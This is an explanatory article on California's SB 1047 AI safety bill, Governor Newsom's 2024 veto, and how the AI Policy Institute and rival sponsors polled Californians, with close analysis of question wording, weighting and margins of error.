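# AI Policy Institute polling of Californians on Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

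## What was SB 1047, and who was polling Californians about it?

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies developing them to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and let the state's Attorney General sue companies that did not. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that advocates regulating AI, polled Californians on the bill in July, August and September. It found more support than opposition each time, and reportedly found after the veto that voters disapproved of Newsom's decision.

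### What the bill would have required

A poll question can describe a bill in only a few sentences, but SB 1047 ran to more than twenty pages and its scope depended on definitions. In the version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the main duties applied only to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have revised the operations thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

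The bill targeted "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Damage on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not.

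Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, setting out how it would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted version. Before release, it would have had to assess the model, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

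Other duties would have continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Employees could have taken safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the bill would have barred their employer from retaliating. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and, if the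 Legislature funded it, a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

This final text was milder than the draft circulating when AIPI began polling. In mid-August Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The successive versions in CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 1047* (2024), show that he also replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a plain statement of compliance to the Attorney General. AIPI's July and August polls therefore measured opinion of a stricter draft, and only the September poll came after the amendments.

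### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Explaining his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether the threshold for regulation should rest on a model's cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

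The bill's text supports part of this. The $100 million floor would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model, whatever operations threshold the state agency chose, and the duties did not vary with the setting in which a customer used the model. But the bill's central prohibition did depend on risk, since it barred release only where a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Size determined which developers had to assess that risk. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill.

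In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also promised to work with the Legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics, which led to a working group and, in 2025, to a narrower law, SB 53. A Californian could therefore want AI regulation and still accept the veto, so support for SB 1047 before the veto is a poor measure of disapproval of the veto afterwards. Newsom did not mention public opinion in the message.

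The Legislature could still have overridden the veto. According to Micheli's *Considering Vetoed Bills in California* (2024), an override required a two-thirds vote of the members of each house by 30 November 2024, when the two-year session ended by law. The newly elected Legislature that met in December had no power to take up the matter. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a list dated 8 October, included SB 1047 as item 62, with 27 votes required. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate in August, enough to override. In the 80-member Assembly, an override needed 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. Lawmakers had already gone home and did not recall themselves to hold a vote, so the veto stood.

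### The AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023. AIPI was open about the purpose of its polling. The mission statement in its September 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, says the AI field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", a role AIPI would fill. It also describes channelling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and using polls to build AIPI's standing with legislators as an expert on AI safety. The July release, *New Poll*, describes the core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, which means AIPI had a view of the answer before it polled the public.

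On its website, AIPI now describes itself in more neutral terms, as "an independent research organization." The site also lists Colson as founder and executive director of the AI Policy Network, a separate advocacy and lobbying group.

AIPI also had working ties to the bill's backers. Three groups co-sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Encode Justice had previously worked with AIPI on a survey about SB 294, an earlier AI bill by Wiener, and AIPI reported the results in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published AIPI's July findings under its own name in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Slingshot, a public relations firm, said in *The Artificial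 Intelligence Policy Institute* that it managed AIPI's launch and regularly offered its polls to reporters as exclusives.

AIPI's funding is only partly documented. The clearest record from 2024 is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which lists grants that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances work on AI risk, was advised to make. It recommended $142,000 for AIPI, $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $50,000 for Encode Justice, so one donor was backing the pollster and two of the bill's three co-sponsors in the same round. However, that round ran in the second half of 2024, the grant to AIPI was for general support, and there is no evidence that it paid for the California polls.

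The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has grown since it polled on SB 1047, but its main source of support appears to be the same. On a 2026 fundraising page, AIPI reported about $2.3 million in charitable funding over twelve months. Of this, $1.635 million came from two Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, and individual donors also contributed. AIPI planned to spend roughly a quarter of its $3.87 million budget for 2026 on polling, research and events.

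### How the surveys worked

YouGov, an established outside firm, ran the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) first national polls. These were a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters, reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), and another that September. The releases for the three California polls of 2024 name no outside pollster. They state only that AIPI surveyed people online and in English. Polling only in English leaves out some California voters who mainly speak another language.

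A survey of this kind draws on an online panel of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. To poll likely voters, the pollster keeps the panellists it expects to vote in the next election, typically by asking whether they are registered, whether they voted last time and whether they intend to vote again. This group never matches the electorate exactly, so the pollster weights the results by counting some answers more than others. If graduates make up 60% of the sample but 40% of voters, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of a response and each non-graduate's as one and a half. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which gives the July results question by question, lists the traits AIPI weighted on: education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", a term it does not define. The list does not include age. Weighting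 can correct an imbalance in the traits a pollster measures, but it can do little if people who join panels differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how they feel about technology.

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of n people, and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. AIPI's margins were wider than that, probably because AIPI allowed for the effect of weighting. Weighting makes a sample less informative, since a few heavily weighted people can swing the total. Solving the formula for n gives the size of the simple random sample that would have had the same margin. The table gives this size for AIPI's polls, including the August one reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, and for a rival survey reported in Bold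 Decision's *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024).

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Stated margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | about 355 |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | ±4.9 | about 400 |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | ±3.09 | about 1,005 |
| AI Policy Institute | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | ±3.5 | about 780 |

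Bold Decision's smaller margin of error matches the formula with no allowance for weighting, so it doesn't show that the survey was better. The groups polled also differ. AIPI described its September respondents as likely voters, while its July respondents were described as voters in the press release but only as "California respondents" in the results. A change of less than about seven points between AIPI's July and August results could be noise, because the chance errors of the two polls combine. Margins are wider still for subgroups, so a party that made up a quarter of the sample would have roughly double the overall margin, or about ten points in July.

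The formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of being picked, which is not true of a panel that people choose to join. It also leaves out any error that comes from the questions, which is where AIPI's interest in the outcome matters most. That interest is not evidence that anyone altered the responses. AIPI released toplines, the overall results for each question, and crosstabs, the same results broken down by group, so that outsiders could check its headlines. For the September poll, it agreed on the wording with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. But a sponsor still decides when to poll, what to ask, how to describe a bill that few respondents have read, and which numbers to give reporters. For example, AIPI's July release reported that 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but left out the 47% who said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to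 their vote. That figure was available in the toplines, and it mattered a good deal to a campaign meant to put pressure on politicians.

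## What did AIPI find before and after the veto?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reportedly polled Californians after the veto and found that they disapproved of Newsom's decision and wanted a new bill. This is unconfirmed, because no release, question wording or results from such a poll have been found. AIPI's home page shows only general figures on attitudes to AI. When the journalist Garrison Lovely asked in The Guardian in October 2024 why Newsom had gone against a popular bill, the evidence of its popularity came from polls in August and September.

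AIPI's polling before the veto is much better documented than its polling after it. Most of the questions were about the bill itself, but in July 2024 AIPI also asked whether Newsom should sign or veto it. The answers are the closest known measure of what Californians thought of a veto.

### The polls before the veto

In November 2023, before SB 1047 existed, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and Encode Justice surveyed Californians about SB 294. They found wide support across the parties for several of SB 294's provisions. In the first result listed, 74% took the more cautious position, including 76% of Democrats, 76% of Republicans and 68% of independents. About three times as many people were concerned about the growth of AI as were excited about it, and only a small minority trusted the technology industry to regulate itself.

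In July 2024, AIPI asked about SB 1047. The question described a law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then said that supporters warned powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, while opponents said the bill would create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. According to AIPI's toplines, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure. Democrats and Republicans were further apart than on the leading question of 2023, with 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supporting SB 1047.

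The July poll also asked about eight elements of the bill separately. Support was highest for requiring safety measures in general (74%), for cybersecurity protections and testing (73%) and for an emergency shutdown capability (73%). It was lowest for the Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator (53%), and for a public cloud computing platform (54%). Opposition never rose above 13%. The differences between elements were mostly in the share of people who were unsure, which ranged from 18% to 35%. Respondents seem to have found it easier to endorse a precaution than to form a view of a new agency.

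The press release on this poll, the AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, contains two errors. It reports 73% support for making companies test large models for catastrophic harm, and 70% among tech workers, but those are the results for emergency shutdown. The crosstabs published with it show 67% support for testing, and 60% among tech workers. The release also reports that 60% of tech workers backed liability for catastrophic harm, while the crosstabs show 73%. One error overstated support and the other understated it, so they look like careless copying rather than spin. The toplines and crosstabs are the safer source.

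AIPI polled voters again in early August and reported that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (62%) and Republicans (57%). The poll's main purpose was to test possible changes to the bill, mostly ones sought by Anthropic, an AI developer that was then lobbying for amendments. AIPI asked respondents to choose between a stricter and a looser version of each point.

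| Issue, August 2024 | Stricter option | Looser option |
|---|---|---|
| The bill as a whole | Leave it as it is: 55% | Moderate it: 23% |
| Enforcement | Enforce safety standards before any harm: 69% | Hold companies liable only after a catastrophe: 17% |
| Whistleblower protection | Cover any safety concern, and contractors too: 69% | Cover only direct employees and breaches of the company's safety policy: 17% |
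| Frontier Model Division | Keep it: 56% | Remove it: 16% |
| Published safety protocols | Forbid redactions: 51% | Allow redactions: 25% |

The stricter option won every time, and Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that technology companies had not yet influenced. Support for that exact version was weaker than he suggested. Since 65% supported the bill and only 55% wanted it unchanged, at least one respondent in ten supported it without insisting on its current form. Wiener then removed the Frontier Model Division and the final text allowed redactions, both against the preference of most respondents. In the September poll worded with Dean Ball, 62% still supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Most people were probably judging the general idea of making AI companies take precautions, and few would have noticed which clauses had been removed.

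Support for the bill rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition rose by almost as much, from 20% to 25%, while the share of people without an opinion fell from 22% to about 10%. The bill's lead barely changed, going from 39 points to 40. Support for individual elements rose in a similar way, from 70% to 80% for liability and from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown. The campaign over the bill may have helped more people make up their minds, or the August sample may have contained fewer undecided people. However, the share siding with the supporters' arguments rose from 57% to 70% while the share siding with the opponents' stayed at 16%, which does point to a real shift.

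In late August AIPI reported that about 70% supported SB 1047, with a margin of error of about four points. It also announced that voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. The blame question asks people to imagine that a catastrophe has already happened. Someone could think a veto reasonable on the evidence available and still hold the governor responsible if it turned out badly. High levels of blame are therefore weak evidence that people would disapprove of a veto when he issued it.

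### Should Newsom sign it or veto it?

In July, AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign or veto "the AI regulation bill, Senate Bill 1047" if the Legislature passed it. Overall, 52% said he should sign it, 14% said he should veto it and 34% were not sure. AIPI asked this near the end of the survey, after respondents had read arguments for and against the bill twice and considered its elements one by one. It followed a similar question about how their own state legislators should vote. Because the same 1,000 people answered all three questions in the table, it shows how much their opinions depended on what AIPI asked them to judge.

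| July 2024 question | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the bill? | Support | 59% | 71% | 51% | 44% |
| | Oppose | 20% | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| | Not sure | 22% | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| How should your legislators vote? | For | 47% | 56% | 38% | 39% |
| | Against | 15% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| | Not sure | 38% | 34% | 48% | 36% |
| What should Newsom do? | Sign | 52% | 66% | 40% | 38% |
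| | Veto | 14% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| | Not sure | 34% | 27% | 47% | 33% |

Few Californians wanted a veto. Even among Republicans, more favoured signing than vetoing, although the subgroup is too small to be sure of the ten-point gap. But the overall majority for signing was thin and depended on Democrats. With a margin of error of 5.2 points, true support for signing could have been as low as 47%. Among independents, the largest group, at 47%, had no view.

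The share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill was seven points lower than the share who supported it, and the share who wanted a veto was six points lower than the share who opposed it. Most of the difference was in "not sure" answers. This may be partly because the question about support explained what the bill would do, and the later question about Newsom gave only its name and number. Among Democrats, 56% wanted their representatives to vote for the bill but 66% wanted Newsom to sign it, while the figures for Republicans and independents hardly changed. The question about Newsom assumed that the Democratic-controlled Legislature had already passed the bill, which some Democrats may have taken as a recommendation.

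The crosstabs also show differences by age, education and occupation. Support for signing stayed between 50% and 53% across age groups, but support for a veto rose from 10% among people under 45 to 22% among those aged 65 and over, with fewer older people unsure. Among college graduates, 59% wanted Newsom to sign, compared with 48% of other respondents. Among tech workers, 64% did, compared with 50% of everyone else, a result AIPI featured in its release. The tech workers' support is striking given the industry's opposition, but the crosstabs do not give the number of tech workers in the sample, and a survey of 1,000 Californians cannot have included very many.

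How well these answers could have predicted reactions to the veto depends mainly on the 34% who were unsure. Suppose that everyone who wanted Newsom to sign disapproved of the veto, and everyone who wanted a veto approved. If all the unsure people also approved, the public would have split 52% to 48% against it. If they divided in the same proportions as everyone else, 79% would have disapproved. The July poll is compatible with anything from a near tie to a large majority against the veto, and no later AIPI question is known to have narrowed the range.

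There is reason to doubt that many of the unsure respondents had firm views. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who backed the bill, cited AIPI's results as proof of the bill's popularity but granted that voters had not thought much about the issue and did not care about it greatly. Another July question shows how easily a survey can hide this. When AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, the results included no "not sure" row. Some 60% said "just right", 25% said it was not aggressive enough and 14% said it was too aggressive. Yet 38% of the same people had just said they did not know how their legislators should vote. Without a way to say "not sure", many probably picked the middle option. A poll on the veto that offered only "approve" and "disapprove" would also have made opinions look much firmer than they were.

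The July respondents were also judging the stricter draft, and none of them had heard Newsom's reasons for the veto.

### Four opinions that are easy to confuse

Supporting a bill, wanting the governor to sign it, disapproving of his veto and wanting a new bill are four separate opinions. A poll would count Wiener, Jack Clark and Mowshowitz all as supporters of SB 1047, but the reactions Mowshowitz collected after the veto show that they combined these opinions differently. Wiener wanted the bill signed and called the veto a setback. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the bill a promising first step but publicly welcomed Newsom's statement about working out the right rules, which Mowshowitz took for diplomacy. Mowshowitz himself condemned the veto but also dreaded the bill that might come next.

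To measure support for the bill, a question has to describe its main duties and state which companies they would apply to. AIPI's July question covered the duties reasonably well but referred only to companies that "develop advanced AI" and did not mention the $100 million threshold. A good question about whether the governor should sign the bill would explain what happens if he signs or vetoes it. A signature would make the bill law, while a veto would normally require its supporters to start over with a new bill in a new session. A supporter who thinks the draft has serious flaws might accept that delay, and an opponent might think a governor should respect a large vote in the Legislature. AIPI's question named the two actions but did not explain the consequences of either.

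A poll question about the veto would ask people to judge a decision already made and the reasons for it. It would have to say that Newsom had vetoed the bill, give his explanation in terms he would accept, and add the supporters' reply. Without his explanation, the question would mostly measure support for the bill again. Even a careful question would pick up feelings about Newsom himself. A Republican with no strong view of SB 1047 might disapprove because a Democratic governor had made the decision, while a Democrat might give him the benefit of the doubt. The party splits from July are therefore a poor guide to how the parties would have divided over the veto.

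The desire for a new bill is the hardest of the four to interpret, because Newsom shared it. According to Fortune (2024), he called for a future bill limited to the high-risk and sensitive uses that his veto message had singled out, which would be a different law from SB 1047. Mowshowitz thought rules on particular uses would burden ordinary businesses and do nothing about the gravest dangers, and Dean Ball feared such rules too. If a poll asked only whether California should pass a new AI safety law, Wiener and Newsom would both say yes, while Mowshowitz and Ball would need to know which law. A useful question would have to let people choose at least between reviving SB 1047, passing a law on high-risk uses and passing nothing.

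In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 57% said California should lead on regulating AI and 16% said it should avoid harsh regulations. The lead was smaller in September, when the alternative was to leave regulation to the federal government. In that poll, 47% wanted California to act if Congress did not, and 34% preferred federal rules alone. Neither question specified a law. Any AIPI finding after the veto that Californians wanted a new bill would count against Newsom only if the question described a bill like the one he had rejected.

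## How much did wording and sponsor shape the results?

In 2024, pollsters put support for SB 1047 among California voters anywhere between 28% and 77%. The lowest figure comes from Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a memo on a poll that Bold Decision ran for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The highest comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), on a poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid YouGov to ask voters across the country nearly the same question and reported the results in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI's results fell between the extremes, including those from the September poll it worded with Dean Ball. So did the results of a team from the University of Southern California (USC)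 and two California State University campuses, published in USC's *State poll* (2024).

| Poll | Sponsor | Respondents | Description of the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters, 18–22 May | Favourable, no opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
| Rosenblatt, for Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters, 9–12 August | Unfavourable, no supporting argument | 28% | 46% |
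| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, 11–13 September | Favourable, no opposing argument | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | AI Policy Institute | 1,018 likely California voters, 13–14 September | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| USC and California State University | Long Beach Center for Urban Politics and Policy | 1,685 likely California voters, 12–25 September | Known only in paraphrase | 56.9% | 14.7% |

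### The Chamber of Commerce poll

Before asking for an opinion, Bold Decision told respondents that SB 1047 would set up a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out bureaucrats' orders. It added that some people thought such rules could drive companies, jobs and investment out of California. The question included no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention safety testing or catastrophic harm. After this introduction, 28% supported "a proposal like SB 1047", 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

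Some of this had a basis in the bill. The draft at the time did include a new state body, but a California Assembly committee's analysis described the body's job as overseeing developers' risk assessments, which is narrower than deciding how anyone could build a model. Wiener removed the body within days of the poll, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The bill also allowed fines of up to $30 million for a repeat violation by a developer that spent $100 million training one model, the bill's threshold, but a company with that budget is not a small startup.

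The order of the questions probably lowered support for the bill as well, because respondents came to it with a very large number of jobs in mind. Just before the question on SB 1047, they read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They were then asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important.

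The Chamber gave the results to Politico's California newsletter before it published the full question. When the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the wording for The American Prospect, Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill told Lovely that the question was "really badly biased". Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, said it looked like an attempt to manipulate opinion rather than measure it. Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the penalties developers could face. Her reply is a fair defence of the size of the fines in the question, but it doesn't justify the claim about who would pay them or the lack of arguments for the bill. Rosenblatt did not comment before the article appeared.

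Bold Decision asked a leading question of the kind campaigns use to find out which attacks work, but its survey was not quite a "push poll." Strictly, a push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers pose as pollsters to spread damaging claims to large numbers of voters, with little interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed about 1,000 people and reported what they said. As a test of attacks on the bill, the result is informative and not especially good news for the Chamber, because fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill even after reading only the case against it. Both Olle and the strategist made this point.

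Rosenblatt's summary also claims more than the answers support. According to the memo, voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 could hold back innovation and hurt jobs, but none of its five questions asked respondents whether they had this concern. They had only read about it in the description of the bill.

### The collaborative poll

According to AIPI's release, AIPI and Ball agreed on the wording of the September poll because critics had attacked earlier surveys showing wide support for the bill. Ball, who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and was sceptical of regulating AI, developed the questions with Colson. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' account after the veto, instead presented the poll as an answer to the Chamber's poll.

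The first question gave the bill's full title and listed its main features: safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and civil lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then presented opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which they considered essential for competition and safety research. Supporters gave the same warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons as in AIPI's July question. After reading both arguments, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

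This question was much fairer than the Chamber's, but not entirely neutral. The official title, which includes the words "Safe and Secure Innovation", slightly promotes the bill. The argument about open-source AI is rather abstract for someone who has never used an open-source model, and the question left out the more familiar warning about jobs and companies leaving the state. Ball's agreement shows that one informed critic found the wording acceptable, though the Chamber might not have.

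Two later questions asked respondents whose arguments they agreed with more. One gave more arguments from each side, including the opponents' view that laws should focus on current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. The other also named prominent supporters and opponents. The supporters included most of the Legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of a large service workers' union. The opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many AI startups and investors.

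| September 2024 question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% to 25% | 68% support | 53% support |
| Agree more with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54% to 28% | 61% to 24% | 46% to 35% |
| The same, with named people and groups on each side | 48% to 33% | 50% to 32% | 47% to 38% |

In the poll, 62% supported the bill. On the last question, which named who was on each side, 48% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 19% were unsure. The two figures can't be compared directly, because agreeing more with a bill's supporters is not the same as supporting the bill. The last question also introduced new arguments, that the bill was vague and would burden startups, so the poll cannot fully separate the effect of the names from that of the arguments.

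The party figures suggest that the names mattered. When the poll added them, agreement with the supporters fell by 11 points among Democrats and rose by one point among Republicans. The same people answered both questions, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the change. If the new arguments about burdensome regulation had caused the drop, agreement should have fallen at least as much among Republicans. A simpler explanation is that Democrats noticed Pelosi and Breed among the opponents and Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, among the supporters. Many Democrats seem to have held weak enough views of the bill that a few names could change them.

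Another question tested the opponents' main argument more directly. 54% of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, while 31% worried more about the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed-source models.

### The co-sponsors' polls and the university survey

David Binder Research had a better sampling method than most of its rivals. It selected voters from the state's voter file, reached them by cell phone, landline, email and text, and interviewed them in English and Spanish. But its description of the bill was one-sided. It told respondents that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. Few people would oppose safeguards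 on a product whose maker already knows it could cause a catastrophe. Support was 77%, and it rose to 82% after respondents learned more about the bill's core provisions.

In September, YouGov put almost the same text to voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action. It found 78% support and 12% opposition, with 54% strongly supporting the bill, compared with 55% in Binder's poll. The results differed by only a point even though the two firms interviewed different populations by different methods, four months apart. Among Californians alone, support varied by tens of points when the description changed. Strong support varied too, and was only 11% in the Chamber's poll. A large "strongly support" figure is therefore poor evidence that people had made up their minds.

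Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) leads with the 80% who said Newsom should sign the bill. Respondents could only choose between signing and rejecting it, and 20% chose "reject", although just 12% had opposed the bill one question earlier. Many of the 10% who had been unsure presumably chose "reject". In July, AIPI asked Californians whether Newsom should sign and allowed them to say "not sure". A third did, and 52% wanted him to sign. The release accurately describes the YouGov poll as national, but its 80% figure is weak evidence of opinion in California.

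The one-sided descriptions also made the bill look more bipartisan. In Binder's poll, 73% of Republicans supported it, only nine points fewer than Democrats. When the question included opposing arguments, Republican support was 53% in AIPI's September poll and lower in July. Those arguments seem to have moved Republicans more than Democrats, so the size of the party gap depended partly on whether respondents had read them.

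AIPI conducted its polls only in English, but two other polls give no sign that it inflated support by leaving out voters who mainly speak Spanish. In Binder's poll, 83% of Latino voters and 82% of white voters supported the proposal after hearing about its provisions. In a Latino Community Foundation poll cited in Economic Security Project Action's release, 75% of the state's Latino voters backed SB 1047.

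The university survey is the best outside check, because the researchers had no evident stake in the bill. It was part of a series of general political polls that began before Wiener introduced SB 1047. USC's *California Elections and Policy Poll* (2024), from the same series, covers 1,416 voters interviewed in January. The September survey mostly concerned the presidential race, the Senate race and ballot measures. It found 56.9% in favour of the bill and 14.7% against, with about 28% taking neither side. USC's release paraphrases the question as being about a recently passed bill requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures. If respondents read only that, the wording favoured the bill, though less than Binder's did.

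USC published these results on 30 September, the day after the veto, but the interviews had ended on 25 September, so the results don't measure how voters reacted to Newsom's decision.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Sampling error alone cannot explain the difference between the collaborative poll and the Chamber's. AIPI's margin of ±3.5 points for 1,018 respondents is what a simple random sample of 784 people would give, so weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by a little under a quarter. Such a reduction is not unusual. The Public Policy Institute of California, a respected non-partisan pollster, gave a margin of ±3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters in *Californians and Their Government* (2024), which implies an effective sample of about 700.

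The margin on a lead is larger than the margin on a single percentage, because a person who switches from support to opposition lowers one figure and raises the other. If s is the share in support, o the share opposed and n the effective sample, the margin on the lead is:

1.96 × √((s + o − (s − o)²) / n)

For the collaborative poll, s is 0.62, o is 0.25 and n is 784, so the bill led by 37 points, give or take about six. The same calculation for the Chamber's poll, using all 1,005 respondents, gives a deficit of 18 points, give or take about five. The two results are 55 points apart, and the margin on that difference is only about eight points. It would be about nine even if the Chamber's poll had lost as much information to weighting as PPIC's did.

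The bill led by 42 points in the university poll, five more than in the collaborative poll. Chance could easily explain that difference, since its margin of error is about seven points. AIPI's July and early August polls also had leads of about 40 points. Support varied among these four polls, mostly because the share of people without an opinion varied, but the lead was fairly steady.

Timing does not explain the Chamber's result either. The AI Policy Institute interviewed voters on 4–5 August, less than a week before Bold Decision started. At that point the bill still included the regulator that the Chamber's question warned about. The two firms may have drawn on different panels and screened or weighted respondents differently, but those differences seem unlikely to have turned a 40-point lead into an 18-point deficit within days.

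This leaves the wording and order of the questions as the leading explanation. To prove it, a pollster would have to split one sample at random, give the Chamber's description to one half and the collaborative one to the other, and compare the answers. No pollster is known to have done this for SB 1047.

Sponsors seem to have influenced the results mainly through the wording. All three polls that gave only one side's case produced the result their sponsor wanted. AIPI also had a stake, but it got a lead close to the university's when it included opposing arguments. Readers need to know both the sponsor and the wording to judge this for themselves, and AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the current standard of the US pollsters' professional association, requires pollsters to disclose both. Neither Binder's summary nor Rosenblatt's memo names the client in its text, though Rosenblatt's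 memo does print its questions in full, which allowed critics to check them.

### Federal or state rules

The pollsters also seemed to disagree about whether California should regulate AI at all. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said that policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% said the state level. Rosenblatt concluded that Californians wanted the federal government, not California, to set AI policy. In the collaborative poll, 47% wanted California to act if Congress did not, and 34% wanted only federal rules.

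These results are compatible because the Chamber asked which level of government was best in principle, while AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if the preferred level did nothing. Someone who preferred a single national law but would accept a Californian one in the meantime would answer "federal" to the Chamber and "California" to AIPI. AIPI and Ball's question was closer to the choice lawmakers faced in 2024, since Congress had not passed a comparable law.

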